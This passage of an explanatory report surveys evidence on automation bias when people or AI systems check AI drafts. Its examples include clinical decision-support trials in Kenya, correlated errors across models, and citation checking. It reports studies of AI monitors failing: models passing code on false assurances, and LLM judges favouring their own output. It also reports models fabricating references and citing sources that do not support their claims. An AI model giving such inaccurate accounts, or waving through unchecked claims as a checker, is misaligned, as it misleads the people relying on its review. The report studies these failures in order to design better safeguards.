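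Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. Missing more errors to avoid false alarms is a bad trade when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does with a drug dose. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging creates no extra work for the person who does it.

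### Where the effect is weaker

Experts sometimes resist wrong suggestions entirely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% of the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% without AI to 46.7% with it, and for very experienced readers it was 63.3% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on the experts.

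Sánchez offers a possible explanation for why results vary so much. When a system points to a spot on an image, an expert can look at that spot and decide. When it gives a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, checking it can take as much thought as reaching one independently. No study in the review tested this idea directly, but it fits both the aneurysm results and the mammogram experiment, in which the system suggested a rating. It can't explain all the variation, because *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that even among studies of systems with a similar role, results differed on whether experts show automation bias.

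A large trial in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors were copying AI text. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history and a preliminary diagnosis, and the 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each one. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received a report from the notes of those who had not (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81).

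Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. It does make wholesale pasting unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether doctors accepted the chatbot's errors. The trial did not plant any errors, and the reports explicitly contradicted the doctors' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the note, though many notes left the relevant part blank. If a chatbot usually reaches the same diagnosis as the doctor, a doctor who relies on it will write much the same notes as one who doesn't. Accepting a few wrong diagnoses would hardly change the overall pattern.

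### What a remedy has to achieve

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the physicians who had it left a lot of correct advice unused.

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious could therefore do more harm than good. Suppose it leads our reviewer to fix ten more of the 50 wrong claims, but also to "correct" ten of the 950 right ones. Those ten are only about 1% of the right claims, yet they cancel the whole gain. With the better model, a single needless change among the 995 right claims would cancel the gain from fixing one more of the 5 errors. Trials that plant errors in a third or half of the advice make suspicion look more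 useful than it would be at these error rates.

### Answering before seeing the draft

The most direct defence against anchoring is to have reviewers save their own answer before they see the draft, as in an independent double-check. If they then change their answer, they should note which evidence persuaded them.

In the English breast-screening data, second readers endorsed fewer recalls when they could not see the first reader's decision, which supports hiding the first answer. But people can still defer to the AI once its answer appears. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When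 they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Keeping the reviewer's original answer on record at least makes these changes visible.

Neither study measured how many errors an answer-first rule prevents compared with ordinary review of a draft. The rule also takes extra time, because the reviewer must redo part of the work.

### Confidence signals

General warnings about an AI system seem to do little, and they don't identify which answers to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

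Case-specific signals have better evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the 2025 trial, the physicians evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

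The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from very small to substantial. The gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The design also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Since half of the advice contained errors, physicians who had only become more suspicious of all advice would probably have scored better too. A trial with errors in one case out of 50 would be a harder test of whether physicians who see the signals still use correct advice.

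### Highlighting doubtful passages

The MIT and Accenture experiment tested highlighting on ordinary business writing. One group received ChatGPT's draft with no marks. A second group saw probable errors highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of information the draft had left out. A third group saw the same marks plus purple highlighting on text that was probably right.

Highlighting helped most with omissions. The group without it detected 17% of them, compared with 54% for the group that saw only errors and omissions highlighted and 48% for the group that also saw probably correct text highlighted. The group without highlighting also missed more errors, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. Highlighting all three categories increased the time people needed by 43% and 61% in the two tasks, with no apparent gain from marking the probably correct text. Highlighting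 only errors and omissions did not add a statistically significant amount of time.

The main weakness is that the highlighting tool was hypothetical. People helped produce the highlights, so the highlights were probably more reliable than an automatic tool's would be. If a real tool overlooks an error, the unmarked sentence may look safe and reviewers may miss the error, just as the breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had not flagged. Highlighting is therefore safest when reviewers still read the whole draft, but those in a hurry will be tempted to read only the highlighted parts.

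### Explanations and opposing arguments

An explanation should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but a fluent one can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI help, and the others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

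Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures offer little support for that. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain format. GPT-4's diagnoses were also correct more often in the step-by-step format (80%) than in the plain format (75%). After adjustment for this difference, the step-by-step format still had an advantage, but it was not significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The gain probably came from better advice and greater willingness to accept it when it was right.

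The list of five diagnoses was the riskiest format. When the first diagnosis listed and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. Only a handful of the 20 cases had wrong advice in any format, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Another approach is to show the reviewer a case against the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. They did better than the others on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but no better overall. When a model is right 75% of the time, a one-point loss in reviewers' accuracy on its right answers cancels a three-point gain on its wrong ones.

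In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research the model's answers online. Participants became more confident in those answers afterwards, even the wrong ones. Asking staff to "check it online" is therefore a weak safeguard unless they know what evidence would count against the claim.

### Training and accountability

In the 2025 trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course could still be misled by wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained comparison group. Trying to change reviewers' attitudes just before the task has not shown a benefit either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, found no significant difference between groups whose attitudes to AI the researchers had tried to influence in different ways. Beck's sceptics did better, but they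 were already sceptical before the study. An employer could include some sceptics among its reviewers, though this would lead to more false alarms.

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. The mammogram experiment did not test this. Beck and colleagues tested a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers and found no meaningful effect. Because the bonus was so small, this result is weak evidence about doctors who could face a negligence claim. But motivation can't make up for missing knowledge, and spotting many of the errors that Beck's reviewers missed required an understanding of the accounting rules.

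Written records can also support accountability. Sánchez cites Sokol's proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. This takes time in every case, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. The form should ask for a reason either way. If only a rejection needs one, accepting the draft is quicker, and Beck's reviewers rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to type in even one number to do so.

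## AI as the second checker

People who review an AI draft tend to stay close to it. An organisation can avoid this by having a person decide first and an AI system check the decision. It can also have a second AI system check the draft before any person reads it. The main risk when AI checks a person is that the person ignores a correct warning. With two AI systems, it is that both make the same mistake and no warning appears.

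### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's first AI checker gave feedback only when an officer pressed a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, AI Consult, which has run in the background of visits since January 2025.

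The officer fills in the patient's record as usual. Each time the officer completes a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines and examples of problems of each severity. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. The officer can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

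At first, Penda ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged that the diagnosis did not mention the anaemia, and the clinician added it. A colleague rereading the note could easily have missed the omission.

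The officer writes an answer before seeing AI Consult's, so the tool can't influence the officer's first decision. But AI Consult receives that answer, which can influence its check, and it has only the information the officer typed. In three of the 12 patient safety reports staff filed during the 2025 study, AI Consult could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

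### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics and compared their visits with those of their colleagues. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its tables add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits in the size of the AI group. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult.

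Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These are relative reductions. The figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% of visits with it, so most of the errors remained.

OpenAI funded the study, its staff co-wrote the paper, and it selected the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians judged the visits from the records alone, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so fuller documentation may explain part of the improvement. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

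The alerts had little effect at first. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, which could be due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded the alerts but did not show them. Penda then coached the officers and told each one how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the comparison group, and the larger reductions in errors came during this period. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

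A green rating from AI Consult was weak evidence that the diagnosis or treatment was free of error. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's last rating of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last rating of the treatment was green. An officer who relaxes on seeing green risks missing errors that the tool didn't flag, which is the omission form of automation bias.

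### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. OpenAI supplied computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

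Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a difference.

The likely reason is that the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of officers saw their patients in different places. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever is on duty, the group with more patients there will look worse. In this hypothetical trial, AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter at both clinics:

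| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group still does worse overall because most of its patients went to Clinic A. The trial's adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is a better guide than the raw percentages. It is still imprecise because it is based on 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it was not statistically significant. A reader would not know from this that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

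### Better decisions and patient outcomes

A panel of family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Some of this difference may again come from better writing, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in several outcomes they could count more directly, including correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

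Better decisions might not show up in patients' outcomes. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston notes that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. For example, a patient with a cold usually recovers even if they get the wrong medicine.

If AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, failures would fall by about 1.4 per 1,000 visits. The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a fall of about 10 per 1,000, from 2% to 1%. Another co-author, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

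Some outcomes can get worse when care improves. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. When an officer rightly refuses to prescribe an antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may go to another clinic.

### Correct alerts that officers did not follow

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%) and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases (28.4%).

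Outright refusals can't account for most of the unjustified responses. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified responses came from officers who followed at least some of the advice. Many of these officers presumably left out an important part of it.

The number of errors corrected therefore depends on both the checker's catch rate and how often staff act on its flags. If an AI system flagged 40 of the 50 wrong claims in the earlier example and staff fully acted on a fifth of the flags, they would correct 8. A better model that flagged 45 would add only one correction if staff acted on the same share. Getting staff to act on half of the original 40 flags would raise the total from 8 to 20. Penda's coaching suggests that this is possible, although the trial itself added no incentives for officers to follow the alerts.

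Pressing staff to follow the AI's advice is risky because some of it is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, before the redesign. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, however, officers fully removed a risk that was in their initial notes. Coaching should therefore reward officers for giving a reason for accepting or rejecting each alert.

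### Why AI models share errors

An AI system can also check another AI system. Such checking is cheap (GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient in the Kenyan trial), and the AI checker doesn't get bored or defer to a senior colleague. The main problem is correlated errors. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and some build new models on the same base. A misconception common in that text can appear in all the models.

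*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Some of the excess must come from the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Using better models may therefore reduce errors without making the remaining errors more independent.

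*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Agreement on a wrong answer is not the same as the correlation *r* in the two-checker formula, which measures how often the models are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation for nine models from seven families. Their task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

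effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With *k* = 9 models and *r* = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best model was right on 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

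### Preference for a model's own output

A model that checks its own draft may favour it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that all of them scored their own output too generously to some degree. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour one another, so a checker from the same family as the model that wrote the draft may not be neutral.

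Much of models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers may be an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked it to choose between its own answer and a better one. When they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the first model still often chose the wrong one. On average, uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some models still showed a smaller bias towards their own answers.

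Using a different model as the checker removes the bias a model has towards its own work. The larger problem remains, because a model that can't answer a question is also poor at grading answers to it.

### Deference to a tool's verdict

AI checkers can show something like automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code. Some of the code came with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes either described a safety check that did not exist (a false assurance) or reported that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

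False assurances in notes lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. When a note described a check as missing, the models tended to look for it and find it, but they often accepted assurances about a check without looking. True notes barely improved accuracy.

An AI draft can contain similar assurances. If the aspirin instruction from the earlier clinic note came with the line "confirmed against the recording", an AI checker might pass the instruction without consulting the recording. A persuasive explanation of why the patient needed aspirin could have the same effect, though Liu and Gao did not test such explanations.

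### Making an AI check more independent

Choosing a checker from another company may bring little benefit. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims as true or false. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

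If both models miss 20% of errors and *r* is 0.36, the two-checker formula gives 4.9 errors out of 50 that get past both. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 4.1, while halving the second model's miss rate to 10% instead reduces it to 3.2. The organisation should therefore choose the most accurate checker for the task and treat a different developer as a secondary advantage.

Hiding the draft's reasoning and assurances should help more, judging by Liu and Gao's results. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably work, and the instruction that did best in early tests failed when the researchers tried it on new code. A separate verification step did better. The researchers had the model check each note against the code in a separate query, then give a verdict after seeing which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false.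 The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The checker also needs the original evidence. If two models work from a transcript in which the software misheard a drug's name, they can agree on the wrong drug. For the clinic note, the second model could replace the second clinician in the aspirin example and list the physician's instructions from the recording without seeing the draft. Automated citation checkers need access to the source, too.

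Asking a model about both a statement and its opposite can expose some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test doesn't catch a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so passing it doesn't prove the model is accurate.

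### What remains for a person

When the models disagree, a person is better placed to decide than a majority vote. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them could have agreed on a wrong answer in at most 1.6%. Sending every disagreement to a lawyer would therefore catch nearly all the errors that the majority vote missed, but the lawyer would have many more questions to review.

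This trade-off can be much worse on ambiguous material. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. A person who reviewed every disagreement would have to read 681 items and would still miss the shared errors. Someone therefore also has to check a sample of the items the models agree on. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. That figure is high partly because the tests matched each false claim with a true one. An organisation can only find its own rate by checking some agreed answers against the source.

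A person can also gather evidence that is not in the record. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The software showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri examined him with a stethoscope, which the software could not do, and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

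## Required citation fields: what to ask for and what each field can catch

A required citation field can give a second checker, whether a person or an AI system, something to check a claim against. But the field can contain an invented case, a misquotation or a real study of the wrong treatment, and no single test finds all of these.

### Five questions to ask about a citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the AI citation errors in American court filings into five types: cases that do not exist, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented rulings. The first four questions below cover these errors. The fifth question covers sources that are out of date or don't apply to the case.

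| Question | Can software answer it? | What gets through if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Usually, if an index covers it | Invented papers and cases |
| Are its details right? | Mostly, by comparing them with the index | Real works with the wrong authors, case name or page |
| Is the quotation exact? | Yes, if it has the full text | Invented or altered quotations |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Only in part | Real sources that do not establish the point |
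| Is the source current and applicable? | Only in part | Overturned rulings, old rules, evidence about the wrong patients |

A simple lookup catches a citation like "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a litigant in Nevada relied on, because it matches no case. But a lookup can miss errors in the details. One lawyer cited a case called Tinch under a database number that belongs to a different case, so looking up only the number would have turned up a genuine decision. The same thing happens in medicine. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated papers.

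Software is good at checking quotations because the task is to compare characters. But an exact match doesn't guarantee that the quotation keeps the source's meaning. If a writer quotes two fragments of a sentence and leaves out the "not" between them, both fragments will match the source.

The last two questions need more judgement. A drug trial may be real, accurately quoted and good evidence for the adult dose, but the patient may be a child. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that existing tests of AI citations check whether the source supports the answer but not whether it suits the user's question. Software can help with the simpler checks, such as flagging rulings that a higher court has overturned.

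### A model form and one claim

Liu and colleagues describe an unsupported citation in a brief from a Pennsylvania case, *Jakes v. Youngblood*. The brief cited an earlier case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that plaintiffs must show exactly what the defamatory statements were and where they came from, even if the statements were upsetting. *Blackwell* is a real case, but the court that decided it did not address that point.

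Suppose that a law firm's AI system drafts this sentence and that the firm requires six fields for every legal claim. The system fills in what it can:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Plaintiffs must show the exact content and origin of defamatory statements, even upsetting ones |
| Source identifier | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007) |
| Exact passage | A sentence copied from page 1128 |
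| Page or paragraph | 1128–29 |
| Who opened it, and when | Empty |
| No source found | Not ticked |

Software finds the case and confirms that the name, court, year and page match. It also confirms that the sentence the system copied appears on page 1128. The citation has passed three of the five tests even though it is wrong.

Because the field is empty, the claim goes to a paralegal, who opens the case at page 1128 and sees that the passage there is about something else. The paralegal enters a name and the date, deletes the citation and ticks "no source found". The software then holds back the sentence containing the claim until a lawyer removes it or finds a case that supports it. If the lawyer finds one, someone must fill in the form again and check that no later ruling has overturned the case.

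A page number takes little effort to add and saves the next reader from searching the source. *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations* proposes that medical authors include page numbers too, which would add only a few letters to each reference. The name and date show who is responsible for having read the source. A log entry that also describes what the reader did is harder to fake than a tick. For example, the sample entry in MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, records that the authors read all 12 papers in their final review in full and dropped three that the AI had called relevant.

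The form must accept "No source found" as an answer. Otherwise, people and AI systems will tend to enter whichever source looks closest. A claim that is the writer's own judgement may have no source, in which case the form should link to the facts behind it.

### How often AI citations fail in medicine

Models do worst when they have to produce references from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of responses were fabricated references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of theirs, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, so later ones may do better, and web search would probably help.

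Models that name real papers equally often can differ widely in how accurately they describe them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but Opus listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for 28.7%. The usual mistake was to give the right first author and invent the others.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the references, while Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Letting a model leave the field empty therefore reduces fabrications, but the references it supplies still need checking.

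Fabrication rates also vary by subject. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every detail. In the narrower field of intensive care for brain injuries and strokes, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression but 28% on binge eating disorder, which has been studied less. A check that works well on common topics may therefore need to catch many more errors on rare ones.

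Some of these references appear in published papers. According to Fortune (2026), an audit by Topaz's team found non-existent references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Human-written articles also contain unsupported citations. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references in medical articles did not accurately support the text, with major errors in 11.9%. Those articles predate the use of language models, so perfect human citation is the wrong baseline for judging AI drafts.

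### Law and general search

Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures don't count citations to real cases that do not support the claim. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check.

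A Stanford study tested legal research tools that search a database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the study found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, these include answers that state the law wrongly and answers that state it correctly but cite a source that does not support it. The study covered products from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest.

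LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes two newer results. In a Vals AI test of tools from July 2025, specialist legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT with web search 80% of the time, so about one answer in five had a problem. The questions and scoring differed from Stanford's, so we can't tell how much the tools had improved. In the other study, 127 law students did legal tasks. Those who used a tool that searched legal sources had about the same hallucination rate as those who used no AI, and those who used a model without search had more hallucinations.

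In general web research, the links usually work but the pages often don't support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and asked an AI judge to compare each claim with the page it cited. Three of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
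| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Someone who only clicked GPT-5.4's links would have found nothing wrong, although more than half of the claims lacked support. The true rates may be somewhat better, because the judge counted uncertain cases as failures and the researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

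GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on its searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. A form that requires several sources per claim could therefore make errors more likely.

How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate.

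### Citations that raise trust without earning it

A citation field can do harm if readers treat a filled field as proof. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased trust in the answers by the same amount whether or not the links were valid.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. They hovered over a citation to see where it led for only 9.8% of the answers that had one. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so people can notice a bad source when they look.

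People may also overestimate how often they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 94.7% said they sometimes, but not always, verified chatbot answers. But when *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded what people did with several chatbots, the highest rates for any chatbot were about 22% of references hovered over and about 12% clicked.

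Other experiments found weaker effects. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. The icons didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of a citation's appearance. They were also poor at spotting errors, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63.

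Whether readers distinguish good citations from bad ones seems to depend on who they are and what they are reading. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred those with fewer citations and marked down those whose citations did not match the reference list.

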